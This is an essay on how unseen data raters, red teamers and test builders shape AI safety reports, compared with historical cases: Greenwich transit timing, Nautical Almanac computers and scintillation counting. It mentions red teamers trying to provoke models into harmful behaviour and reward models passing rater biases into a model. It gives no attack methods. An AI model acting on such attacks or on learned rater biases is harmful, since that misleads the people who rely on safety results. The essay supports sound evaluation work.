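# The uncredited labor behind AI safety: data raters, red teamers and evaluation builders

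## The work behind a safety claim

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish a safety report with each major release. In these reports, they typically claim that the model refused a certain share of dangerous requests, resisted certain attacks, or did better or worse than human experts at a hazardous task. Each claim depends on judgments made by people whose identities readers seldom learn. Some compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, and some tried to provoke the model into misbehaving. Others wrote the test questions, checked the answers, or took the test themselves so that the model's score could be compared with theirs.

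Sociologists call this kind of labor invisible work, meaning work that a result depends on but that its readers, and often its users, cannot see. Much of the writing about invisible work in AI concerns fairness to the workers. A separate question is whether keeping them out of sight also makes the results less reliable. Laboratories have relied on unnamed assistants since at least the seventeenth century, so there is a long record in which to look for an answer.

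### Tracing one percentage

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, contains a typical safety claim. Anthropic sent the model single messages asking for something harmful, in seven languages and across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. It reported a "harmless response rate" of 99.53% (±0.08 percentage points) on the Claude.ai website and 94.67% without the website's standing instructions to the model.

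A response counted as harmless if it did not help with the requested harm, and somebody had to decide what counted as help. In one scenario, the model declined to name a dose for an injection, then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic marked many such answers as failures because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. It describes its grading as "deliberately conservative". Under a more lenient rule, a higher percentage of the same answers would have counted as harmless.

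Accurate grading matters more as the score approaches 100%. The recorded failure rate on the website was 0.47%, or about one answer in 213. A grader who misjudged one answer in 200 would make more mistakes than there were recorded failures. A margin such as 0.08 points normally covers chance variation between prompts or repeated runs. It does not normally include label noise, which is the share of labels that differ from what a careful, informed judge would give.

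Human judgment enters during training, well before the test. Data raters are paid to label data or judge a model's answers. Usually, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This record is called a preference label. Engineers collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer raters prefer. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers use the reward model because raters could not read every answer themselves. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, but shared habits, such as favoring a long, confident answer over a short, correct one, do not, and training can pass them on to the main model.

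Anthropic describes its crowd workers in two sentences. It says it engages them through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that the platforms must share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces. The sentences omit the number of workers, their countries and their pay. In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card for the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences in the opening section on training.

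Red teamers do adversarial testing, which means they try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the fault. The name comes from American military exercises in which some troops played the enemy. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe a workforce that includes salaried employees, contracted security firms, the more than 50 outside experts who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and several hundred untrained crowd workers whom Anthropic told to make its model behave badly. Over 2,000 volunteers took part at one hacking conference in 2023. Successful attacks can later become test questions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult requests that came partly from human red teaming.

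An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can or will do. An evaluation builder is anyone who writes, reviews or maintains its tasks, answers, scoring or software. Evaluation builders include question writers and answer checkers. Answer checkers confirm the answer key, which lists the answers the evaluation treats as correct, or test the rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring answers that have no single correct form. For its longer test conversations, Anthropic has policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for an imaginary user. An older Claude model then writes that user's messages, and grading follows a rubric for the particular kind of risk.

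Even routine software maintenance can change a test result. When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The differences are small, and Anthropic does not consider them meaningful, but they reversed the two models' ranking on this test.

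Models now do some of the grading as well. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a Claude model to score political even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts, while policy experts reviewed long conversations about disordered eating. Automated grading still depends on the earlier judgment of whoever wrote the grader's criteria and checked that it applied them properly.

Unlike a refusal rate, many claims about a model's dangerous knowledge depend on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Anthropic treats any score of 0.221 or more on the virology test as notable because that was the experts' average. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 0.58. How alarming that is depends on who the experts were, how well the questions fitted their training and how hard they tried.

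### Pay, credit, traceability and responsibility

People who discuss these workers often conflate pay, credit, traceability and responsibility for errors, which can vary independently. Pay is what a worker earns for the job. Credit is public attribution that counts toward a person's reputation or career. Traceability is a record, public or private, that links a result to the person who produced it and the conditions they worked under. Responsibility for errors is the duty to answer for a mistake and correct it, along with any penalty that follows.

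Crowd workers usually get a wage but no credit. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies compensate some outside experts with prestige, job prospects or free use of the company's models instead of money. Sometimes only the employer gets credit. Anthropic thanks its external testers and names Trajectory Labs, a firm that attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for roughly 74 hours with over 6,500 requests. The firm gains a reputation from this, and readers learn something about the test conditions, but the individual testers remain anonymous.

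A paper can give a useful record of its contributors without naming them. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, recruited its human baseline participants separately from the experts who built the test. It matched each participant's field to the questions and reported that 74.4% of the group held doctorates and nearly half specialized in biology. Readers can use these details to judge whether the participants were suitable people to compare a model with.

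Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes paid evaluators who first scored a practice dialogue and could continue only if their scores came close to the standard answers. This rule screens out careless evaluators, but it would also exclude a careful evaluator who disagreed with a wrong standard answer, even though the mistake was someone else's.

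### Who cannot see whom

*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) examines software that people use to work together and what it shows or hides of their labor. Star and Strauss argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. Observers see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a straining muscle, and people negotiate which indicators count. In a safety report, the main indicator is a percentage, which shows almost none of the labor behind it.

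The podcast Talking About Organizations, in its summary of the article, distinguishes cases where only the product is visible, cases where only the worker is visible, and cases where neither is. All three occur in AI safety. A published test question may have no named writer. Google's short film about its leading red teamers had over a million views by 2025, according to Gillespie and colleagues, but outside researchers have little opportunity to study what commercial red teams do. A preference label normally stays inside the company, as does any record of the rater.

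Reliability also depends on who lacks information about the work, and most often that is the reader. When OpenAI summarized the tests of its GPT-5.6 models, it said the automated search for weaknesses took over 700,000 hours of processor time, and described the human part as the work of "expert humans and external testers". A reader cannot tell from this whether there were ten people or a thousand.

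A developer that buys labels through a platform may not know the workers either. It deals with the platform, and what it knows about working conditions may come from a contract. Gillespie and colleagues note that labor becomes harder to trace when companies divide it among workers around the world. If a batch of labels looks odd, the developer may have no way to ask the person who made them why.

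Finally, workers may not know what their work is for. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes people who record their voices or upload pictures of friends and family without learning which systems will train on the material. The same lack of information could affect ratings. A rater might mark a medical answer differently if they knew it was meant for frightened patients and not for doctors.

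Withholding some information from observers and raters can improve a result. In a blind count, the observer does not know what result is expected. Similarly, a rater who cannot tell which model wrote an answer cannot favor that model. This kind of blinding hides the hoped-for result, but people can still be told the purpose of their work, although a badly designed procedure may hide both.

### How invisibility could harm reliability

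The claim to be tested is that low visibility makes results less reliable, meaning further from what careful, informed people would find if they repeated the work. Low visibility could plausibly have this effect in four ways.

1. The conditions of a judgment go unrecorded. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires at least the number and qualifications of the people behind a human baseline, and warns that small groups give noisy estimates. Where that information is missing, a low human score could mean a hard test or the wrong participants.
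2. People who see a fault cannot make it heard. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be in no position to refuse a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public. A rater on a platform may have no line to the developer at all.
3. Effort goes to what brings a reward. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies neither ask employee red teamers for linguistic, historical or ethical expertise nor reward it. If so, testing should be thorough on technical exploits and thin wherever harm depends on language or local custom.
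4. Skilled people avoid the work or leave it. A job that adds nothing to a career is a poor choice for anyone with alternatives. This is the hardest route to observe, since people who turned the work down leave no labels or attacks to compare with those of the people who took it.

So far these are hypotheses. For the red-teaming essay, researchers at Microsoft drew on their earlier studies and the history of content moderation but collected no new data. None of the examples above measures how much hiding workers reduces accuracy.

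### Rival explanations

Hidden workers can produce bad results for reasons that have little to do with being hidden, the most familiar being low pay. Williams and Miceli report that contractors in the United States earned $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar tasks. People on such wages may rush or take on too much, whether or not anyone knows their names. Williams and Miceli argue for workers' rights and do not compare the quality of the two groups' labels, so their essay cannot show whether lower pay led to worse work. They insist that visibility is "certainly not enough" without better pay and a voice in decisions.

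Time pressure may also explain why testers miss things, since even a famous expert would miss some with only a week to test a model. Gillespie and colleagues describe early red teaming that began while design teams were still wondering which harms to look for.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Fable 5.1 and ran most of the model's evaluations itself. A company in that position can choose easier questions or a more lenient grading rule, though its interest does not prove that it did. In this case, Anthropic graded strictly and published the lower figure of 94.67%, which was worse than the figures for its recent models.

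Unblinded grading can bias results even when graders act in good faith. A grader who knows which answers came from the new model, and hopes that model is safer, may resolve doubtful cases in its favor. Naming the grader in the report would not remove this source of bias.

These causes often occur together with invisibility. Outsourced piecework is often low-paid, hurried and anonymous, so when it fails, it is hard to tell which of the three was to blame. Cases where the causes occur separately are more informative, such as a well-paid worker whom nobody could see, or a named one who went wrong under pressure from a sponsor. Remedies also help to separate them. If results improve when an employer raises wages, allows more time or conceals the expected answer, and the workers stay anonymous, then invisibility was probably not the main cause. Two questions therefore apply to every later case,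 from Robert Boyle's laboratory in the seventeenth century to the AI evaluations of 2026. By which of the four routes could invisibility have harmed the result? Would low pay, haste, the sponsor's interest or a lack of blinding explain the harm just as well?

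## Assistants at Boyle's laboratory and Greenwich, 1660 to 1840

Robert Boyle (1627–1691), best known for his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, ran a large and crowded private laboratory. Other people did much of the work there, and Boyle published the results under his own name. In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), the historian Steven Shapin asked who these people were and why hardly anyone at the time thought they deserved to share authorship.

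Boyle's assistants built apparatus, prepared chemicals, worked the air pump and carried out trials. His contemporaries called them laborants, operators, artificers or amanuenses (secretaries who took dictation), and used "servants" for all of them. "Technician" became common only in the twentieth century, according to Science Musings (1990), a column that summarized Shapin's article soon after it appeared.

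Shapin traces Boyle's sole authorship to the social order of the time. Servants depended on the masters who paid them. They had no vote, and by custom the master spoke for them, much as a husband spoke for his wife. A gentleman supposedly had no employer to please, so his testimony carried more weight. People also ranked knowledge above skill, and explaining what a vacuum showed about air counted for more than getting an air pump to hold one. Because Boyle directed the work and vouched for it, on this view the experiments were his even when others worked the pump.

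The arrangement applied even to Denis Papin, who had a medical degree and had published scientific work before Boyle hired him. Papin planned a large part of the experiments he performed for Boyle and wrote up the results. Boyle published them in 1680 as sole author, acknowledging some of Papin's contribution in the preface. Boyle had named Robert Hooke in 1660 as one of the men he asked to design an air pump, so *Science Musings* slightly overstates the case when it says that Papin is the only scientific servant Boyle ever named.

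Most of the others appear in Boyle's texts without names, and often because something had gone wrong. Shapin noticed that Boyle could attribute a failed trial to an assistant's carelessness or clumsiness, but had no need to mention the assistant when a trial succeeded. Boyle's readers therefore learned more about his assistants' mistakes than about their skill. A reader who failed to repeat an experiment would have had trouble telling whether they needed a better pump or a better operator. Shapin's subject is authority and credit, however, and he does not attribute any false result to Boyle's treatment of his staff.

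### Timing a star by eye and ear

An assistant's effect on a measurement is easier to follow in the records of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal from 1765 to 1811, employed one assistant at a time. The historian Mary Croarken, quoted in the University of St Andrews' biography *Nevil Maskelyne*, says the assistant observed the Sun, Moon, planets and stars, often at night, corrected the figures for refraction and instrument error, and made a fair copy. Royal Museums Greenwich, in *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal, help solve the longitude problem?*, calls processing these figures tedious and poorly paid. Many assistants took the job for the training.

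David Kinnebrook, a schoolmaster's son from Norwich, arrived in May 1794. One of his main tasks was to time transits, the moments when stars crossed the meridian, the north–south line overhead. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, describe how he did it. Five vertical wires ran across the telescope's field of view, with the middle one marking the meridian. As a star drifted toward a wire, the observer looked at the clock, then went on counting the seconds by ear from its beats. He noted how far the star was from the wire at the last beat before it crossed, and how far beyond the wire it was at the next beat. He then turned the two distances into a fraction of a second:

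*t* = *n* + *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *n* is the last beat before the crossing, *a* is the star's distance from the wire at that beat, and *b* is its distance past the wire at the next beat. If the star was three units short of the wire at beat 14 and two units past it at beat 15, it crossed at 14 + 3/5, or 14.6 seconds. The observer repeated this at all five wires, which a star typically reached about 40 seconds apart, and averaged the results.

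Maskelyne wrote in the published Greenwich observations that his transit times and Kinnebrook's agreed until August 1795. Kinnebrook then began to record transits half a second later than Maskelyne did, and by January 1796 the gap had grown to 0.8 seconds. Maskelyne considered this a gross error because he believed the method was good to about a tenth of a second. He supposed that Kinnebrook had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own" and would probably never get over it. Maskelyne dismissed him that winter "with reluctance", calling him diligent and useful in other respects.

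The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 arcseconds every second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The gap of 0.8 seconds corresponds to 12 arcseconds of longitude, or roughly 370 meters at the equator. No navigator of the time could fix a ship's position that closely at sea, but others relied on Greenwich as the standard. Its astronomers set the observatory clock by star transits, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock.

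### Kinnebrook's side of the story

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists knew the case from the textbook history by Edwin Boring, who had only Maskelyne's version. Kinnebrook's letters to his family resurfaced in 1985. The National Maritime Museum's *Photocopies of the correspondence of David Kinnebrook* run from June 1794 to February 1796, almost his whole time at the observatory. In a notice of the *Isis* article *A Vitious Way of Observing*, the historian of psychology Christopher Green (2025) called the article the fullest account of the dispute so far. Its title is Maskelyne's phrase, and "vitious" means faulty.

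Mollon and Perkins use the letters to show how badly the two men got on. Soon after Kinnebrook arrived, Maskelyne let him choose whether to dine with the family but made it clear that he should eat alone. Kinnebrook broke a wire in the telescope that October and a plumb line the following January, and Maskelyne rebuked him both times. In November 1795 Kinnebrook wrote to the astronomer William Herschel about a new comet, unaware that Maskelyne was jealous of Herschel, and Maskelyne was very displeased. By December Kinnebrook suspected a plan to marry him to a Mrs. Wilkinson, the niece of a Dr. Shepherd. Maskelyne urged him to meet her, but Kinnebrook replied that his father advised him to stay single. He reported this in a letter home and lost his job within two weeks of writing it. Mollon and Perkins consider the timing error a sound pretext for the dismissal but suspect that it was not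 the real reason.

Lund (2023), in *'A Vitious Way of Observing'*, also finds in the letters a months-long disagreement about timing that Maskelyne failed to understand. Lund argues that if Maskelyne had taken his assistant's view seriously, he might have discovered 20 years early that observers differ systematically. In a letter of March 1795, Kinnebrook explains the observatory's transit instruments to his father, giving one rule for a fixed star and another for the Sun (Cambridge University Library catalogs it as *Letter from David Kinnebrook, 1985*, after the year of the photocopy). His method does not seem confused, at least at that date.

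Kinnebrook may still have been partly at fault, though. Mollon and Perkins counted how often he and Maskelyne used each final digit in the manuscript book of transits. Observers who estimate tenths of a second well should use all ten digits about equally. Maskelyne favored 0, 2 and 3. Kinnebrook leaned toward whole seconds from his first autumn, and a year later he was rounding most of his readings and seldom giving tenths. The intervals he recorded between wires also became less regular, with their typical standard deviation rising from 0.35 seconds in October 1794 to 0.46 a year later. Maskelyne's had been 0.27 in May 1794.

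Rounding to the nearest second makes a reading too early about as often as too late, so it could explain the growing scatter but not, by itself, why Kinnebrook was steadily behind Maskelyne. Kinnebrook may also have been careless, unhappy or tired. In August 1795 Maskelyne had asked him to stay up until between one and two in the morning to observe stars around a late transit of the Moon. To explain the steady lag, psychologists later proposed that people perceive whatever they are attending to, here the beat or the star, slightly sooner than anything else. In modern experiments that effect is only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. Switching attention from ear to eye may take 0.3 seconds, so if the two observers switched in opposite directions, that could explain part of the gap. Nobody had an independent measure of when a star crossed the wire, so we cannot tell from the records which man was closer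 to the true time.

### Bessel compares practiced observers

Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, an astronomer at Königsberg in Prussia, read about the dismissal in a history of the Greenwich observatory that appeared in 1816. *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) quotes letters showing that Bessel took years to see its importance. In January 1819 he accepted that an observer might time every star too early or too late, but he thought that practice could cure the fault and that he had taught himself to avoid it. Maskelyne had assumed much the same, which weakens Lund's suggestion that listening to Kinnebrook would have been enough. Bessel had no assistant to blame, and he still found it hard to believe that a careful person could be consistently wrong without being able to help it.

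Bessel gave up this belief after he compared himself with other astronomers. By early 1821 he had found that J. H. Walbeck, a visitor to Königsberg, timed stars an average of 1.041 seconds later than he did. Kinnebrook had been dismissed over a smaller gap. Friedrich Argelander timed stars 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, and wrote to him that he was baffled by the difference.

In his 1823 report, Bessel also argued that the difference between Kinnebrook's transit times and Maskelyne's was involuntary. He reasoned that Kinnebrook knew his chief thought him late and must have wanted to record his transits earlier, yet did not close the gap. Bessel could make this argument only because Maskelyne had published the size of the discrepancy and Kinnebrook's name. Like Boyle's servants, Kinnebrook had got into print for a failure, and the entry proved useful to science for a reason Maskelyne did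 not foresee.

Astronomers came to call such a difference the personal equation. If observers A and B time the same transit, the personal equation of B relative to A is

*E* = *t*(B) − *t*(A)

and subtracting it puts B's later observations on A's scale:

corrected *t*(B) = *t*(B) − *E*

If Maskelyne is A, Kinnebrook is B and *E* is 0.8 seconds, a transit that Kinnebrook recorded at 14.9 seconds is corrected to 14.1 seconds. Maskelyne would have recorded that time, but it may not be the true time.

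Personal equations should also add up across several people. In May 1823 Bessel wrote to Wilhelm Struve, who directed the observatory at Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia. Argelander was 1.22 seconds later than Bessel, and Struve, by way of a comparison with Walbeck, was 0.80 seconds later than Bessel. Argelander should therefore be 0.42 seconds later than Struve, and a visit by Argelander to Dorpat would test this. In July, after Struve had sent his results, Bessel replied that their differences were changing, as Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's had. He thought he and Struve might be 1.2 seconds apart in a few years. He was certain that he and at least two of the other three did not observe correctly. Because the differences changed, even very good observers needed their corrections remeasured from time to time.

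### From correction to surveillance

Observatories could deal with a steady personal difference more simply by having one observer time a whole series of stars. If an observer is late by *E* for every star, the recorded interval between two stars is (*t*₂ + *E*) − (*t*₁ + *E*) = *t*₂ − *t*₁, so the lateness cancels out. The astronomer F. B. G. Nicolai pointed out to Bessel in 1821 that the difference would not harm the accuracy of the results, provided that one observer did not relieve another in the middle of a series. If one did, the difference between them would enter the interval, and nobody could correct it afterward from a table of transits that did not name the observer for each star.

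Records of this kind can also be used to control staff. Schaffer argues in *Astronomers Mark Time* (1988) that the managers of the great observatories responded to the personal equation with "vigilant surveillance of subordinate observers". They also divided the work more strictly and mechanized part of the observing. George Airy became Astronomer Royal at Greenwich in 1835, and the printed volumes for 1836 to 1840 have a column for the observer of each transit. The largest group on his staff was adolescent boys who did calculations. According to *When Life Interrupts Science*, Airy worked hard to reduce the skill their jobs required, which turned the observatory into "a sort of factory".

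Hoffmann disagrees with Schaffer about the early years. He found twelve measurements of differences between observers from 1823 to 1832, and only four were part of regular observing. Keeping one observer on each series was usually enough for everyday work. If he is right, the error did not force managers to watch their assistants so closely, and they chose to do so later, as observatories grew and divided up the work.

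After 1796, such surveillance gave an assistant who knew why Kinnebrook had gone a good reason to make his times match Maskelyne's. The two columns would then have looked more precise but given astronomers less information about the stars. This is conjecture, but a blind comparison, in which neither observer saw the other's times until both had finished, would have removed the temptation.

### Checking the Nautical Almanac

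Maskelyne hired Kinnebrook again, this time to do calculations rather than use the telescope. In 1801 and 1802 Kinnebrook did piecework at home in Norwich as a computer, which then meant a person who calculates. He died in May 1802, aged 30. His calculations were for the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables from which sailors could work out their longitude by measuring the Moon's distance from the Sun or a star. The tables cut the arithmetic for one such measurement from nearly four hours to about thirty minutes.

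In *Tabulating the heavens*, Croarken (2003) studied the small network of computers who prepared these tables between 1765 and 1809. At first, two people calculated the tables for January to June and two others calculated those for July to December. The members of each pair calculated the same tables separately, and a fifth person, the comparer, looked for differences between their results. The computers' pay began at £70 an almanac and rose to £75 the following year.

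This is independent duplication, in which two people do the same work separately and someone compares the results. Suppose each computer gets one entry in 100 wrong, at random. Both will get the same entry wrong about once in 10,000 entries, and the comparer will miss it only if they arrive at the same wrong number. (Physicists later used two observers' separate counts of the same events to estimate how many both had missed.) The comparison won't catch faulty instructions, because two computers who follow them will get the same wrong answer.

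Comparing two sets of calculations is a reliable check only if they are done separately. Maskelyne dismissed two computers who had copied from each other. Their figures agreed, but because of the copying, the agreement was not evidence that either set was right.

The scheme depended very little on public credit. John Edwards of Ludlow, for example, was officially credited with one set of calculations, but after he died in 1784 it emerged that his wife, Mary, had done most of the work. She carried on in her own name. Sailors using the tables had never needed to know who she was, because the comparer checked her figures against someone else's. Accuracy depended on Maskelyne's office being able to send a doubtful figure back to the people who had produced it.

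Maskelyne handled disagreement in opposite ways in his two systems. A difference between two computers meant that a figure needed checking, and either of them might be at fault. When Maskelyne and his assistant Kinnebrook differed over a star, Maskelyne decided that Kinnebrook was at fault, although he was himself the other party. This was partly excusable, because a fresh calculation could settle a dispute over a table, whereas no one could observe the same transit again. Even so, the 0.8-second difference showed that two trained people could use the eye-and-ear method in good faith and get different times. Maskelyne treated it as information about Kinnebrook alone, much as a company today might discard an AI rater who often disagrees with the others. Astronomers went on mixing different observers' times for another quarter of a century before Bessel measured the difference between observers.

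## Observers who counted flashes of light, 1908 to 1930

Early physicists of radioactivity relied on observers' eyes even more than astronomers had. From about 1908 they counted alpha particles, the heavy, positively charged particles that radium and some other elements give off. The particles struck a screen coated with zinc sulfide, and each one made a faint flash, or scintillation. An observer in a dark room watched a small patch of the screen through a microscope and counted the flashes. The flashes left no mark, so nobody could check a count afterward.

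Much of the evidence that atoms have a nucleus came from this method. Ernest Rutherford used it at Manchester and then at Cambridge, where he took over the Cavendish Laboratory in 1919. That year he also reported that alpha particles could break up nitrogen nuclei and knock out protons, a process physicists called artificial disintegration. To find out which other elements would break up, he and his colleague James Chadwick needed people who could count the flashes made by protons, which are fainter than those made by alpha particles.

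### The Cambridge drill

Almost fifty years later, James Chadwick told an interviewer that it is very easy to imagine flashes, and that he turned counting into a drill partly to prevent this (*James Chadwick*, Weiner, 1969). Observers first let their eyes adapt to the dark. They counted for one minute, then rested for at least another. Chadwick got the most consistent results at about 40 flashes a minute and found counting unreliable above 80 or below 10.

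Two research students took turns counting while a third person wrote down the numbers. The students had a general idea of the experiment but seldom knew its details, and nobody revealed individual counts until the end of a short series. This made the counting nearly blind, but not completely, because Rutherford and Chadwick usually knew roughly what numbers to expect and sometimes counted themselves.

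The students did this on top of their own research, and Rutherford and Chadwick usually thanked them briefly in the published paper. In December 1921 one of them, Charles Ellis, kept getting much lower counts than Chadwick, who was alternating with him. Chadwick called Ellis's counts "most uncertain" in the laboratory notebook and rejected them. As at Greenwich, one of the two people who disagreed had decided who was right. Ellis may well have been missing flashes, but his counts would also have been lower if he had imagined fewer flashes than Chadwick did.

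Rutherford's counts were often much higher than other people's, and Chadwick told Weiner that Rutherford was not a very good observer. Before the drill existed, Rutherford's team reported a new particle, a kind of helium with a mass of 3, coming out of oxygen and nitrogen. Chadwick took part in some of those experiments, saw no sign of the particle and doubted the observations. By 1924 he and Rutherford had concluded that the report was a mistake.

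### Estimating what both observers missed

A person counting alone cannot tell how many flashes he has missed. In 1924 Hans Geiger and his colleague Werner, at Germany's national standards laboratory, had two observers watch the same screen through separate microscopes. Each observer tapped a key on seeing a flash, which marked a moving paper tape. Geiger and Werner could then see which flashes both observers had caught.

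Suppose *N* flashes occur. The first observer catches a fraction *p*₁ of them and the second a fraction *p*₂, so their totals are

*n*₁ = *p*₁*N* and *n*₂ = *p*₂*N*

If the two observers catch or miss flashes independently, the second catches the same fraction of the first observer's flashes as of all flashes. The number they share is therefore

*n*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂*N*

Multiplying the two totals gives *p*₁*p*₂*N*², and dividing by the shared number leaves *N*:

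*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

For example, if one observer records 80 flashes, the other 75, and 60 of these are the same flashes, then *N* = 80 × 75 / 60 = 100. Between them they saw 80 + 75 − 60 = 95, so both missed about five. The first observer caught 60 of the second's 75 flashes, which makes his efficiency 80%. The second caught 60 of the first's 80, or 75%. (The same sum can be applied to two testers' lists of faults in an AI model.)

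The independence assumption fails if some flashes are harder to see than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 flashes are bright and both observers see them all, but each sees only a random half of the 50 faint ones. Each records 75, they share 62.5 on average, and the formula gives 90. The estimate is too low because both observers tend to miss faint flashes, so their records overlap more than the formula assumes.

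Imagined flashes raise the estimate instead. If each observer in the first example also recorded ten flashes that never happened, at different moments, the totals would be 90 and 85 with 60 still shared, and the formula would give 127.5. The formula can correct for flashes that observers miss, but it assumes that they never record flashes that didn't happen.

Chadwick tested Cambridge students by this method in October 1925 and wrote in a paper the next year that the laboratory's counters were "trustworthy". But he wrote in his notebook in January 1926 that the test worked best at 10 to 15 flashes a minute. Above 20, it became hard to tell which taps belonged together. The students normally counted at two or three times that rate, so he had judged them under easier conditions than those they worked in.

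### What Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about

Chadwick was defending his counters because a rival group had challenged their results. Hans Pettersson, a Swedish physicist, and Gerhard Kirsch led the group at the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna. In 1923 they reported protons from beryllium, magnesium, lithium and silicon, although Rutherford and Chadwick had found that silicon gave none. Two Cambridge students replied that the Vienna group was probably seeing stray alpha particles from its radioactive source.

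The Vienna team was partly right. In 1924, with a new arrangement of the apparatus, Rutherford and Chadwick found protons from seven more elements, including magnesium and silicon. After that, the argument was mainly about carbon and oxygen. Pettersson and Kirsch said that both broke up, but Rutherford and Chadwick found no sign of it. Rutherford's model of the nucleus was also at stake, since he had based it partly on which elements broke up.

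For three years each side blamed the other's equipment. Pettersson and Kirsch thought the Cambridge microscopes were too weak. They also objected to the Cambridge radium source, because its gamma rays lit up the screen and hid faint flashes. They preferred polonium, which left the screen dark. Chadwick doubted the Vienna team's claim that observers could reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's by its brightness.

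Both groups followed careful routines. Observers in Vienna also waited for their eyes to adapt, counted for only 20 or 30 seconds at a time, rested between counts and worked limited hours each week. A recorder called out the start and end of each count. Pettersson spent a few days in Cambridge in May 1927 and discussed all this in detail with Chadwick and Rutherford, but they reached no agreement.

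### Chadwick takes over the counting

Chadwick arrived in Vienna on December 7, 1927. For several days Pettersson showed him experiments that Chadwick thought irrelevant, and they had at least one very loud argument. On Saturday evening they finally tried carbon, with polonium as the source. Chadwick saw no protons, but two of the Vienna counters found a few.

He wrote to Rutherford that the Vienna method of counting was quite different from theirs. Three young women did all the counting. Pettersson had told him that the men got bored with routine work and eventually couldn't see anything, while women could go on forever.

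On Monday, with Pettersson away, Chadwick took charge. He left the apparatus alone and had the women count as usual, but he decided the order of the settings himself. He ran them up and down the scale, he told Rutherford, "like a cat on a piano". These are the counts he sent home:

| What could reach the screen | Flashes in each 20-second count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered alpha particles and any protons (1.2 mm absorber) | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
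| Protons only (8.3 mm absorber) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Protons only (14.7 mm absorber) | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Protons only (36.3 mm absorber) | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Protons only (76.6 mm absorber) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Nothing from the carbon (alpha particles cut off) | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

The thicker absorbers stopped scattered alpha particles but would have let protons through, so any flashes in the middle four rows were supposed to be protons from carbon. In the last row Chadwick had cut off the alpha particles, so nothing could have been breaking up the carbon. The women still counted 2.25 flashes on average, more than in any of those four rows. The flashes they reported, whether from stray radiation or imagination, did not depend on alpha particles hitting carbon.

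The first three proton rows together have only 25 flashes in 15 counts, or 1.67 per count. That is about 0.6 below 2.25, roughly the difference chance would produce. A weak signal could have gone unnoticed, and Chadwick said only that he doubted there was much from carbon. Modern atomic masses show he was right, because an alpha particle needs about 6.6 million electronvolts to knock a proton out of ordinary carbon, and those from polonium have 5.3 million.

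The test was not neutral, though, because Chadwick used the rules of his own laboratory, Vienna's rival. He showed that the Vienna team could not get consistent results under those rules, as it did under its own. He was also intimidating. One person who was there remembered that nobody talked and the only noise was the rattling of his keys, and the counters may have done worse than usual because they were nervous. Flashes were also arriving at only about five a minute, a rate at which Chadwick did not trust counting even in Cambridge.

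These are good reasons not to judge the women's skill by that evening's work, but they are a weaker defense of the claim about carbon. If alpha particles were knocking out protons, the counts should have dropped when Chadwick cut the particles off, whether or not the women knew. Nervous observers might have missed some protons, but that would not explain why they saw as many flashes without the beam.

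### Keeping it quiet

Chadwick got the same result on Tuesday and told Pettersson, who was furious. On Wednesday he told Stefan Meyer, the director of the institute, who was angry too but offered to retract the Vienna results publicly at once. Chadwick turned the offer down, and they agreed to let the subject drop.

This spared the Vienna team a humiliation and suited Rutherford, who disliked public quarrels. It also suited Cambridge, because physicists who learned how badly scintillation counts had failed in Vienna might have started asking about the older counts behind the nuclear atom.

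Other physicists still thought the dispute was open. Walther Bothe and his assistant Fränz in Berlin continued experiments meant to help resolve it, and groups in Halle and Paris also took it up. As late as 1931 the Oxford chemist Alexander Russell wrote that the differences between Cambridge and Vienna had "still to be satisfactorily explained". These laboratories were trying to explain a discrepancy that Chadwick and Meyer could already explain, at least for carbon. Some of the work was still useful, because the laboratories helped to develop electrical counters that needed no human observer.

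Meanwhile Chadwick had two graduate students, Julius Chariton and Clement Lea, study scintillation counting itself. They were surprised by how little systematic work anyone had done on a method behind so much of atomic physics. In a 1929 paper they compared three trained observers with twelve untrained ones. The untrained observers counted less steadily, and their results differed both from those of the trained observers and from one another's.

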